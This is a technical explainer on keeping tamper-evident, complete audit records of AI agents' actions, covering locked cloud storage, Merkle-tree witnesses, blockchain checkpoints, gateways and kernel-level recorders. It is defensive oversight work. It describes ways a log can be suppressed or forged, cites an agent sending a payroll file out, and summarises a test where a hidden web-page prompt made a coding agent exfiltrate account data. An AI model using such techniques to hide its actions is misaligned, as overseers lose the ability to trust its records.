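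Google's Bucket Lock sets one minimum age that every file in a bucket must reach before it can be deleted. According to Google Cloud, the policy also covers files that were already there. With a one-year policy, a month-old log would stay protected for another 11 months, while a two-year-old log could be deleted immediately. The customer can reduce or remove the policy until they lock it. Locking is irreversible, though the customer can still extend the period. Google also offers a lock for individual files, and in its "Locked" mode the customer can only extend the period.

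| | Amazon S3, compliance mode | Azure, locked container policy | Google Cloud, locked bucket policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest retention period | 100 years | 400 years | 100 years |
| Uploading over a protected file | Creates a new version and keeps the old one | Fails | Fails, or keeps the old version if versioning is on |
| Deleting the surrounding account or project | Removes the protected data | Azure refuses to delete a storage account that holds protected blobs | Google blocks it until someone removes a restriction called a lien |

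All three services can stop an ordinary administrator from deleting a log. An auditor can't tell from the label "immutable" whether the strict setting is on, and so should ask for the mode and the end date. S3 can report both for each version of a file.

### What still defeats the archive

The easiest attack is to stop logs from reaching the archive, because the attacker doesn't have to defeat the archive's lock. In AWS's *Set up centralized logging at enterprise scale by using Terraform*, filters in each application's account determine which logs go to the central archive. If someone narrows a filter to exclude the document agent's tool calls, new records of those calls stop arriving, while everything already in the archive stays valid.

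A feed can also lose events by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes that existing research studies how to make logs immutable, and instead examines whether they stay complete and fast under real load. Numbering the events helps because the archive can detect a gap, such as a jump from 4,017 to 4,052. A regular "nothing to report" message also helps, like the digests CloudTrail delivers for hours with no activity. Neither method can detect the loss if the harness never produced the event.

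Someone could also leave a locked file intact but unreadable by destroying its encryption key. AWS warns that Object Lock doesn't protect against this. Google Cloud won't let anyone destroy a key that encrypts locked files until the files' retention periods have ended and no holds remain. An administrator may still be able to disable the key, which makes the files unreadable until someone enables it again. Without Google's protection, destroying a key is permanent, and Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* describes the affected data as "crypto-shredded". A firm that worries more about losing the log than about who reads it may be better off letting the cloud provider manage the keys.

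The one documented way around compliance mode is to delete the AWS account that holds the log. AWS explains in its advice on closing accounts that the account's S3 bucket is deleted too. Large customers usually group their accounts into an organisation, and whoever runs the organisation can close a member account from the console. AWS limits closures to 10% of member accounts in any 30 days, but an attacker needs to close only the account that holds the log.

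The closure is at least visible, because AWS says the console labels the account "CLOSED" for up to 90 days before the closure becomes permanent. A firm with an alert for this has time to react. It can also have S3 copy each locked file, with its retention settings, to a bucket in an account that belongs to a different organisation.

Google's lien has a similar weakness, because a project owner can remove it. With the lock for individual files, Google applies the lien only "at best effort", so a customer should check that it exists. On Azure, if a customer stops paying, the ordinary terms of their contract with Microsoft determine how long the data survives.

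The cloud provider is harder to guard against, since a retention lock is a rule in the provider's own software. Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, assessed both Amazon's and Microsoft's locks against US rules for financial records, and Microsoft says it hired the firm to assess its lock. Such a review is good evidence that customers can't get around the lock, but it can't rule out that the provider's own engineers could.

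This matters more when the provider also runs the agent. If the document agent runs on Amazon's AgentCore and the firm archives its log in S3, one company operates both the platform and the archive, even though the firm has separated its own accounts. Keeping a copy with another cloud company would fix this, but the firm would have a second system to run.

The remaining threat is a customer that wants the record changed. Compliance mode protects well against this because the customer gives up its power to delete entries before it knows which ones will embarrass it. After the payroll incident, the security team can't remove the entry even if the chief executive orders it to. But the customer chose what to collect, could have held each event long enough to edit it before locking it, and could show an auditor a different bucket.

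Dividing duties inside the firm doesn't fully solve this. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) imagines a company staffed by agents, where one executive agent runs operations and another oversees the evidence system. It warns that evidence is weaker if the agents, logging, keys and audit all sit in one trust domain. Yet both executives report to the same CEO agent, and most human firms have the same structure. Separate administrators make it harder for one person to alter the log quietly, but offer less protection if their common boss wants it altered.

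### Who keeps the record and who wrote it

When the vendor hosts the agent, customer-controlled storage usually means a scheduled job that downloads the vendor's export into the firm's locked bucket. The firm then keeps the record, but the vendor still writes it. If the vendor's software left payroll.xlsx out of the log before the download, the bucket would preserve the incomplete log, and no administrator could correct it.

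*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an internal audit that relies on the provider's logs and on the same family of AI models as the agent under audit. In the worst case, this audit finds nothing. The result follows from the model's rule about what counts as evidence, so it doesn't measure how often real audits fail. But the reasoning still applies to the locked bucket, because storing a false vendor log more securely won't reveal that it is false.

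If the vendor changes a log after the customer downloads it, the two copies will differ. Frequent downloads therefore leave the vendor less time to alter the log before the customer has a copy.

That may not settle the dispute, though. If the firm's copy mentions the payroll file and the vendor's doesn't, the vendor can say the firm edited its copy before locking it, and the lock can't disprove that. To show which copy is the original, the firm would need the vendor's signature on the export, or evidence from someone outside both companies.

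If the firm runs the harness itself, it would no longer depend on the vendor's account of what happened, and its archive might satisfy its own managers. But the firm would then both write and store the log, so a regulator or an angry employee would have the same objection to the firm that the firm had to the vendor.

A separate source has to come from another observer of the action, which is why *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls for completeness tests against a record the agent does not write. One example is the mail gateway's trace of the document agent's email. The trace would be a separate source even if the firm kept it in the same bucket as the harness's log. Copying the harness's log to three different clouds would not add a source. The trace can confirm that the email went to the auditor, but not that the agent had opened the payroll file first.

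## The case for outside witnesses to the log

An outsider who has never stored the log can settle which copy is the original when the firm's copy has an entry about the payroll file and the vendor's doesn't. The outsider needs only a checkpoint, which is a short signed statement of the log's entry count and latest hash at a certain time. Supporters argue that this makes it much less important who stores the log, because a changed copy won't match the checkpoint.

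The open-source package halo-record shows why someone other than the vendor has to hold the log's checkpoints. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Brian Kuan wrote it to sit inside an agent and record each tool call, model call, data access and approval as one line in a hash-chained file. Anyone can check or rebuild the file without a key, so the vendor could delete a day of embarrassing entries, recompute every later hash and hand over a file that passes all its checks. To address this, Kuan proposes that an outside witness regularly store a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the latest hash.

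Suppose the document agent's log has 4,100 entries on Monday night and 4,350 on Tuesday night, and the vendor sends the witness a checkpoint each night. On Friday the vendor deletes Tuesday's 250 entries and reseals the chain. Entry 4,350 of the new log, if there is one, records something the agent did later in the week, so its hash doesn't match Tuesday's checkpoint. The witness can prove that somebody changed the log, but not what is missing, because it never received the entries.

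Someone who holds the chain can edit an entry and then reseal it, which a commenter asked about in brian_kuan's *Show HN*, the forum thread where Kuan presented the package. So a chain held by the vendor doesn't prove that nobody edited it, although the package's documentation, *halo-record*, says that it does and that only completeness requires a witness. The documentation also overstates what a witness can prove, which is only that nobody removed an entry after a checkpoint covered it.

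The same commenter argued that a vendor who publishes promptly to the customer doesn't need a third party. Kuan accepts that customers can act as their own witnesses. This works in a dispute with the vendor if the vendor signs each checkpoint, because the vendor then can't disown it. It doesn't help a regulator who suspects that the customer and the vendor have agreed on a new version of the log. Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in whether outside witnesses are needed.

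### Cutting off the end of a log

Outside checkpoints also fill a gap left by forward-secure keys. With these keys, the logging machine replaces its key with the key's hash after each entry and erases the old one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining the protection such keys should give. Schneier and Kelsey added a hash chain. Ma and Tsudik showed that neither design stops an intruder from making an obvious attack, deleting the most recent entries.

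Suppose an intruder breaks in after entry 4 of the document agent's log and deletes entries 3 and 4. Entries 1 and 2 still have valid authentication codes, and nothing in them indicates that more entries followed. If the machine keeps logging, its next valid entry will be number 5 and the gap will be obvious. If the log stops at entry 2, the trusted machine that checks it can't tell an attack from an idle agent unless it knows how many entries to expect.

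Ma and Tsudik solve this by combining the signatures on all the entries into one running signature and erasing the separate ones. To pass off the first two entries as the whole log, the intruder would need the running signature as it stood after entry 2, which the machine no longer has and nobody can feasibly extract from the current one. The drawback is that a verifier has to check every entry to verify any one of them.

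The scheme also assumes that the machine worked as intended until the break-in. A vendor could save the running signature after every entry, then go back to any saved signature and rewrite the log from there. If someone else holds the checkpoints, the vendor can rewrite only the entries since the last one without being detected.

Schneier and Kelsey proposed that logging machines could witness each other's logs. Two machines exchange their current hashes, and each writes the other's hash into its own log. Anyone who rewrites one log then has to rewrite the other too. A firm that uses agents from several vendors could cross-link their logs this way, though it would gain little if all the agents ran on one vendor's servers.

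### Dating a document without trusting the clock-keeper

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses the closely related problem of proving when a document existed without trusting the service that dates it. A client sends the service only the document's hash, so the contents stay private. The service returns a signed certificate with the hash, the time, and data from the previous client's certificate. When the next request arrives, the service also tells the earlier client who sent it.

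These links stop the service from back-dating a document, because it has already issued the certificates that followed the earlier date and none of them contains the document's hash. They also stop it from post-dating a document, because it doesn't yet have the requests that will come just before the later date. A suspicious challenger can ask the next client for their certificate, then the client after that. The only remaining way for the service to cheat is to invent a chain of clients longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

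The paper also describes a scheme with no central service. The document's hash seeds a random-number generator that picks a fixed number of people from a public directory, and each of them signs the hash and the date. A vendor using this scheme couldn't choose its own witnesses. To cheat, it would need a document whose hash happened to pick only accomplices. If half the people in the directory were corrupt and the scheme picked 40 people, finding such a document would take about a trillion attempts on average.

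Bayer, Haber and Stornetta's *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) suggested combining many clients' hashes into one and printing it in a newspaper, which libraries would preserve in many places. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has printed its hashes in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020).

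Crosby and Wallach applied similar ideas to logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assumed that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the first entry, which fits a hosted agent much better than the assumption that an intruder arrives later. Their logger must be able to prove that a particular entry is still in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's. With a hash chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might require 800 megabytes of data. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a tree.

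### Proofs from an eight-entry tree

Suppose the document agent's log has grown to eight entries, and entry 2 is still the one that mentions payroll.xlsx. The rules below come from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for public logs of website certificates. The logger hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

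```
                     root
                 /          \
           h1234              h5678
          /     \            /     \
       h12       h34      h56       h78
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
    h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h2 is the hash of entry 2, and h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. The logger puts the byte 0x00 in front of each entry before hashing it and 0x01 in front of each pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The checkpoint contains the root and the number of entries.

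An inclusion proof shows that an entry was in the log. An auditor who has the checkpoint asks about entry 2, and the vendor sends the entry along with h1, h34 and h5678. The auditor then computes:

1. h2 = H(entry 2)
2. h12 = H(h1, h2)
3. h1234 = H(h12, h34)
4. root = H(h1234, h5678)

If this root equals the one in the checkpoint, entry 2 was in the log in exactly this form. The auditor hasn't seen the other seven entries, but if entry 1 is short and predictable, they could use h1 to confirm a guess about it.

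A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a witness stored a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and now receives one for eight. The root of the six-entry tree was H(h1234, h56). The vendor sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the witness makes these checks:

1. H(h1234, h56) must equal the old root.
2. H(h56, h78) gives h5678.
3. H(h1234, h5678) must equal the new root.

Both roots depend on the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries haven't changed. If the vendor had deleted "payroll.xlsx" from entry 2 in the meantime, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of it would produce both roots.

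The proofs stay small because doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. That is 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 21 hashes.

Someone still has to ask for the proofs, because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, a log is not tamper-evident if the logger knows that nobody will audit a given entry. They require clients to pass each new checkpoint to auditors immediately, so that a client who later sides with the logger can't withdraw it. For the same reason, a firm should forward the vendor's checkpoints to its witness as they arrive rather than waiting for a complaint.

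### Split views and countersigning

A dishonest vendor could present a split view, keeping two versions of the log from the start and showing the firm one that includes the payroll file and the regulator one that omits it. Both versions pass every check above because each is consistent with its own earlier checkpoints.

Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. Its logs let website owners discover that somebody has issued a certificate in their site's name, but a dishonest log operator could show such a certificate to the victim's browser while hiding it from the site's owner. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat their auditing methods, conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the solution to other work.

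Before countersigning a new checkpoint, a witness can compare it with the last one it signed. In the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log's keeper sends the witness the new checkpoint, the size of the earlier one, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness checks the keeper's signature, the size and the proof, saves the new checkpoint, and returns a dated countersignature. In the protocol's example, a log grows from 20,852,014 to 20,852,163 entries and the proof consists of four hashes.

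The witness must check the old size and save the new checkpoint in one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could leave it with the older checkpoint on file. If the proof fails, the witness must refuse to sign, but it may keep the request, which could be good evidence against the keeper because the keeper signed the checkpoint in it.

An honest witness countersigns only one version of a log, so a vendor with two versions needs different witnesses for each. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends accepting a checkpoint only if a set number of witnesses have signed it. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two versions need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, and the vendor would need to corrupt only that one. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would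 have to sign both versions, but two witnesses going offline would be enough to prevent any new checkpoint from qualifying.

The vendor could also create two logs with different names. Witnesses identify a log by its name and keys, so they would countersign both. The customer's contract should therefore name the single authoritative log.

Another trick is to show the regulator a checkpoint from before the incident. The countersignatures are dated, so a regulator can reject any that are more than a day old. The protocol's designers are still discussing how people who monitor logs should get fresh checkpoints from witnesses.

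A witness can do all of this without understanding the log's contents. As transparency.dev explains, a witness to a log of device firmware couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Similarly, a witness to the document agent's log would sign a false entry about the payroll file because it couldn't tell that the entry was false.

### Who runs the witnesses today

The existing networks developed around certificates and software. Certificate Transparency is in everyday use, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists two production logs. Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, has a public log called Rekor. transparency.dev includes Sigstore among the logs covered by OmniWitness, an early witness network. A successor, ArmoredWitness, consists of 15 small devices kept by custodians around the world.

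Those 15 devices are less independent than they sound, because a single team at Google, TrustFabric, is behind the network. In its article, the team counts the network as one "reputational unit" and calls for more such units. A regulator who doubted Google would have little reason to count the devices as 15 separate witnesses.

More operators are starting to run witnesses, but few are ready to support evidence that may be needed in court. Google runs development and staging witnesses on a best-effort basis and is still preparing a production one. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a staging witness that the operator has load-tested with 50,000 logs and a production witness that is still under construction. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says its witness is fairly likely to run into bugs and that nobody gets paged when it goes down.

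A firm could apply now to have these services witness its agents' logs as an additional check. The log would need to be a Merkle tree, though, because the protocol requires short consistency proofs and a plain hash chain such as halo-record's can't provide them. A witness that holds only halo-record's count and latest hash can't tell whether a new checkpoint extends the old one, so someone has to recompute the chain from the full file.

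Failed checks don't always mean fraud. In 2025 a software bug put incorrect data into two entries of one of IPng's certificate logs. IPng retired the affected part of the log that September and set up a replacement. An agent vendor could make the same kind of mistake, and would have to explain it in public instead of quietly repairing the log. That is inconvenient for an honest vendor, but the same restriction stops a dishonest vendor from secretly changing the log.

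### Timestamps and blockchains compared

A firm that doesn't want to depend on a witness network can use a timestamp authority, a service that adds the date to a log's hash and signs the result. This works with any log format and shows that the vendor didn't write the log after that date. But the authority doesn't compare a new hash with earlier ones, so a vendor could have two versions of a log stamped on the same day and later produce whichever suited it.

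A public blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain and anyone can read. If the vendor publishes its checkpoints there from a known account, everyone sees the same list, so anyone could see whether the vendor had published two different checkpoints for the same period.

| Where the checkpoint goes | What the reader must trust | What the parties must settle first | Would a second version of the log show? |
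|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and signing key | Which authority | No, unless someone collects all the timestamps |
| Witness network | That too few witnesses are corrupt to support two versions | Which log, which witnesses and how many signatures | Yes, if the required number is high enough |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running and nobody rewrites it | Which account and program publish the checkpoints | Yes, if it comes from the same account |
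| Newspaper | That archived copies survive | Which newspaper and which notice | Yes, if it appears in the same place |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. That is somewhat overstated, because their design requires the vendor to announce its account and program beforehand. Otherwise the vendor could publish two histories from two accounts.

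They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. They say that a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain for two companies that have already agreed on an auditor. The document agent's vendor and its customer already have a contract and can name a witness in it, so they probably don't need a blockchain. The case for one is stronger when agents from companies with no prior relationship delegate work to each other and something goes wrong.

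### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype, the Agent Flight Recorder, that combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a blockchain. It intercepts each tool call and stores one event with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task. The researchers left out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

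The recorder converts each event into a standard sequence of bytes, so that the same event always has the same hash, and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree and links the tree's root to the previous batch. For batch t with Merkle root M(t), the value it publishes is:

R(t) = H( M(t), R(t−1) )

Only this 32-byte value and a link to the previous one go on the blockchain. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next batch's link no longer matches anything.

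The researchers tested the system on simulated agents that made up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds. They added one layer of protection at a time and tried each attack at ten positions.

| Attack | No integrity protection | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Full system with blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
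| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The Merkle trees caught changes to the last event because the sealed batch still contained the event's original hash. This works only if the forger can't or doesn't change the sealed hashes. A vendor that controls them could rebuild the trees just as it could rebuild the chain, so only the results for the full system are relevant to a customer who suspects the vendor.

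Those results are limited too, since a perfect score means ten out of ten positions in a single run. According to the paper, detecting that the end of the log was cut off after a break-in requires a copy on another machine. A vendor could also delay publishing a batch while it decides what to keep, so someone has to watch for late checkpoints. Completeness is explicitly not a goal, and nobody can tell from the log alone whether the vendor dropped an event before sealing the batch.

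The overhead was small. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, while a plain log took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. Around one event in 100 took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was signing a blockchain transaction, which a production system could submit in the background. In a replay of 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event, far less time than it normally takes to open a file or send an email.

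To estimate the blockchain fees, the researchers sent 100 transactions to a test network and measured the computation each one used. They then projected the cost of publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events, assuming fixed fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency.

| Events per checkpoint | Directly on Ethereum | On a cheaper network built on top of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
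| 100 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | $689 | $0.23 |

Fees and currency prices fluctuate, so these figures are only a rough guide, but on the cheaper network cost is clearly not the obstacle.

The recorder also made logs easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured events returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the incidents and wrote the queries themselves. The improvement came from the structure of the events, so a vendor could offer it without any cryptography.

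The study shows that outside checkpoints can expose a forked log at low cost. It doesn't show that the checkpoints have to be on a blockchain, because it didn't compare the blockchain with a timestamp authority or a witnessed log.

### Signatures that have to last for years

A checkpoint from 2027 may be evidence in a lawsuit in 2035. By then someone may have stolen the signing key or broken the signature scheme, and a forged checkpoint dated 2027 could look like a real one. Bayer and colleagues proposed a solution in 1992. The log's keeper timestamps the log and its signature together, using a stronger method, while the old method is still secure. The new timestamp shows that the signature already existed when only the real signer could have made it. The keeper can repeat this whenever the current method starts to look weak.

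When renewing a certificate, the keeper has to stamp the log as well as the old certificate. The old certificate contains only the log's old hash, so if somebody learned how to make two different logs with the same hash, the certificate would fit both, however often the keeper had renewed it. Haber and Stornetta's original paper suggested renewing the certificate alone, and the 1992 paper, which they co-wrote, corrected the mistake.

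Renewal therefore requires hashing the whole log again with a stronger function. A witness that holds only a 32-byte root can't do this, so whoever stores the entries must. This gives the firm another reason to keep its own copy of a log that the vendor may delete.

Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 2026 on cryptographic weaknesses makes this more pressing. Because the companies named no algorithms, a firm can't tell whether the signatures on its logs are affected. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but brought their own adoption of NIST's post-quantum standards forward to the first half of 2027. A firm whose logs must last would be sensible to find out now which cryptographic schemes its vendor, witnesses and timestamp authority use, and to renew old timestamps on a similar timetable.

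Some witnesses already support post-quantum signatures. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* recommends countersigning with ML-DSA-44, a version of one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. IPng publishes keys for both ML-DSA and Ed25519, an older scheme that is not post-quantum. Sigsum, another transparency-log project, supports only Ed25519 and the hash function SHA-256. Its designers offer no alternatives because they consider this simpler and more secure, but switching to another scheme would mean changing the design.

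Checkpoints can remain useful even after a signature scheme fails. Haber and Stornetta noted that the links in their scheme fix the order of documents without relying on signatures. If the firm, its auditor and a newspaper archive all have the same checkpoint from 2027, a forger who can fake the vendor's signature in 2035 still can't change their copies. To make a different log match those copies, the forger would have to break the hash function. A witness may shut down while the firm still needs its logs. IPng promises to support its staging witness until December 2029, with a new key every year, so a firm that needs its logs for ten years should save the countersignatures and the witness's public keys itself.

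## The case for a recorder outside the agent's software

Locked buckets, witnesses and timestamps protect an entry only after the harness has written it. If the harness leaves out payroll.xlsx, they preserve a log without it. Some researchers therefore want a second recorder, outside the harness's control, so that an investigator can compare the two records. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue in *HANSARD* that the suspects produce the record, so a design that secures the storage but trusts whatever captured the events guards against the wrong threat.

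A second writer is also a program, and whoever runs it could tamper with it. Its value depends largely on where it runs, which determines what it can record and who can switch it off.

### Where a recorder can sit

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) ranks six ways of attaching oversight software to an agent by how reliably the software can intercept an action. Code embedded in the harness and hooks that the harness runs before and after each tool call rank as strong. Gateways and local adapters that forward session events rank as moderate. The lowest-ranked are bridges, through which a hosted platform forwards its own events, and observers that receive a report after the action.

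Much of this order reverses when the goal is evidence. Code embedded in the harness can stop a bad email, but anyone who takes over the harness also takes over the recorder. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a toolkit that signs records of tool calls, includes a recorder of this kind and warns that it shares memory and environment variables with the agent. Programs often store keys in these settings, so an intruder in the harness might be able to sign false records. An observer that collects the mail provider's trace the next morning can't stop the email, but it gets a record that the agent's vendor didn't write.

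| Recorder | What it could record of the payroll incident | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the harness | Every step | Anything an intruder or the vendor removes | Whoever controls the harness |
| Gateway | The requests to open both files and send the email, with the results | Files on the agent's own machine, and any action that bypasses the gateway | Whoever runs the gateway |
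| Operating-system recorder | Which program opened payroll.xlsx and what it did next on that machine | Events on other machines, and often the reason for the action | The machine's administrator |
| Receiving service | The request it received and the answer it gave | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The service's operator |
| Recorder in trusted hardware | Whatever passes through it | Whatever doesn't | The machine's owner can switch it off, but shouldn't be able to change its code unnoticed |

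### A gateway with no way around it

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, records each request, passes it on and records the result. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, so one gateway can often handle many tools.

The record is complete only if the agent has no route around the gateway. Kodathala's two runtimes had one because their built-in tools stayed switched on beside the gateway. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) designs a setup without such a route for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Network rules block all of the agent's traffic except to the service that looks up internet addresses, the gateway, and the model provider. The tool servers sit behind the gateway and hold all the credentials, so an agent that found another route would still lack credentials.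 If it stole some and contacted the cluster's control interface directly, separate rules there would still forbid certain actions, such as deleting a running program.

This setup still has gaps. Model calls go straight to the provider, so the gateway records tool calls but not prompts. It also doesn't record calls to tools the provider runs itself, such as web search. A firm that wants to record prompts has to send model traffic through the gateway too. Address lookups can also carry small amounts of data out. Podala Narasimha analyzes four attacks in theory but reports no measurements.

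For the document agent, the firm would have to stop attaching the shared folder to the agent's machine as an ordinary disk. If the agent can reach the folder only through a file server behind the gateway, opening payroll.xlsx leaves a record that the harness didn't write. This works even when a vendor hosts the harness, because the folder and the mail account belong to the firm, which can require the vendor's agent to reach them through the firm's gateway. A gateway is therefore probably the most practical second writer for a hosted agent.

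The firm also has to decide how much the gateway should keep. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes recording the time, tool, operation and outcome, plus an identifier that links a task to the agent that delegated it. The gateway doesn't need to inspect prompts or contents, which keeps salaries out of the record. But an investigator might then learn only that the agent sent an email, not what it attached.

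*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a fuller record, which stores each tool call's full arguments, output and decision in a signed hash chain. It draws on Aegis, a firewall that checks each call before it runs. Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks and blocked all 48 attacks its developers prepared. Those attacks tested whether Aegis could stop an action, so the result is little evidence that its records are complete.

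A gateway on the agent's own machine needs protection from the agent. *Epistemic Guard* presents a proxy that runs as a separate process and starts the tool servers itself, after removing its signing keys from the settings they inherit. The proxy numbers and signs every log entry, and a verifier can check the signatures against a public key stored elsewhere. Someone with administrator rights on the machine could probably still obtain the proxy's keys.

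*Governed MCP* (2026) puts the gateway in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent runs in a sandbox, can't reach the gateway's memory, and has to go through the gateway to use any of the machine's services. The gateway adds each decision to a hash chain in less than a microsecond. But it writes the chain to a ring buffer, a fixed-size store that normally overwrites its oldest entries, so the firm would have to copy entries elsewhere before they were lost. Each entry records the tool's arguments only as a hash, so an investigator who suspects that the agent opened payroll.xlsx could test that guess against the hash but couldn't read the file name from the entry.

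### Recording from the operating system

An agent can write and run a script whose actions may never pass through a gateway or appear in the harness's log. The operating system still has to open each file and start each program the script uses. On Linux, an administrator can record these events with eBPF, which attaches small programs to the kernel. The kernel checks each eBPF program for safety before loading it, then runs it whenever the chosen event occurs.

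*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to collect two streams of events. One contains the text that passes between the agent and the model, which AgentSight copies from the encryption library while the text is unencrypted. The other contains the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. AgentSight then links a file access to a model's reply if the agent started the program that opened the file, directly or through another program, if the access came within a fraction of a second of the reply, or if the same file name appears in both.

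In one test of AgentSight, researchers told a coding agent to download and build a project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which got the agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the chain from the web page to the outside server in 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model reviewed the result and identified an attack. This single demonstration doesn't show how often AgentSight would miss an attack. Over three coding tasks, AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average and by 4.9% at most.

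Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, tackle a trail that passes through a file. Their recorder marks the agent's process and spreads the mark according to four rules:

1. A program that a marked program starts is also marked.
2. A file becomes marked when a marked program writes to it.
3. An unmarked program becomes marked when it reads a marked file.
4. When a marked program ends, the program that started it is marked.

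In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read the file. Langfuse's trace contained the steps the agent reported but nothing that happened to the file afterwards. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs and slowed a demanding workload by between 0.2% and 3.5%. The researchers had designed the scenario to produce exactly that chain. They also acknowledge that Langfuse can trace activity across programs if every program involved passes on a trace identifier, which an unrelated program would not normally do.

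Zheng and colleagues' claim that monitoring at the kernel leaves no system action unobserved looks too strong, given the blind spots in Agent-Warden, a later system. If the document agent had copied the salaries into a temporary file and a nightly script had emailed that file, Agent-Warden could have linked the script to the agent but couldn't have shown the email, because it doesn't yet record network connections. It also misses files that programs access through two faster Linux methods, memory mapping and io_uring, and can lose its marks when the machine restarts. Its fourth rule can also produce false links, since a program may ignore what its helper did.

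They also call the kernel boundary tamper-proof. That may hold against an agent with ordinary permissions, but an administrator can unload the recorder. Cui and colleagues say they trust the kernel and the privileged program that loads Agent-Warden. On a hosted platform, both belong to the vendor, and a customer usually can't install anything there. This type of recorder therefore suits a firm that runs the harness itself and worries about the agent or an intruder.

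Kernel events also reveal little about why an agent acted. Sardianos and colleagues object that agents influence one another through ordinary language, which leaves no trace the kernel could record. An agent that opens payroll.xlsx produces the same kernel event whether it is following an employee's request or a hidden instruction. AgentSight partly addresses this by also recording the model's traffic.

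### Sello's signed receipts

When the agent asks a service to do something, the service knows what it received. Figuera's paper, whose objection to self-written traces came up earlier, proposes that the service sign a receipt. The protocol is called Sello, and for the payroll file it would work like this:

1. The firm creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public one goes into the agent's authorization token, the credential that the agent shows to services, and the token's issuer signs the token. A hijacked agent can't swap in another key, because that would invalidate the issuer's signature.
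2. The agent asks the file service for payroll.xlsx and presents the token. The service checks the issuer's signature and reads the firm's public key from the token.
3. The service returns the file or refuses. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result ("success", "error" or "denied"), and hashes of the request and the response.
4. The service encrypts the receipt with the firm's key and signs the package with its own key. A hash of the token stays readable on the outside.
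5. The service sends the package to a public log, which returns a proof that it has added the package.
6. Later, the firm hashes its own copy of the token and asks the log for every package with that hash. It checks the log's proof and the service's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

In symbols, the package that the log stores is:

package = Sign( service's private key, Encrypt( firm's public key, receipt ) )

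Neither the agent nor its vendor has the file service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. If the firm still has the service's response, it can hash the response to show that it is exactly what the agent received. The mail gateway's trace contains no such evidence about the payroll file.

If the vendor issued the token, it could insert its own public key, and the firm wouldn't be able to read the receipts. If the agent used a second token that the firm didn't know about, a search for the first would find nothing. The firm should therefore control the issuing of tokens and have the services accept only those.

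Someone who steals a signing key can put any date inside a forged receipt, so Sello sensibly goes by when the log accepted the package. Once a service revokes a key, the firm rejects anything the log accepted from that moment on but keeps trusting receipts accepted earlier. Forgeries accepted between the theft and the revocation still pass.

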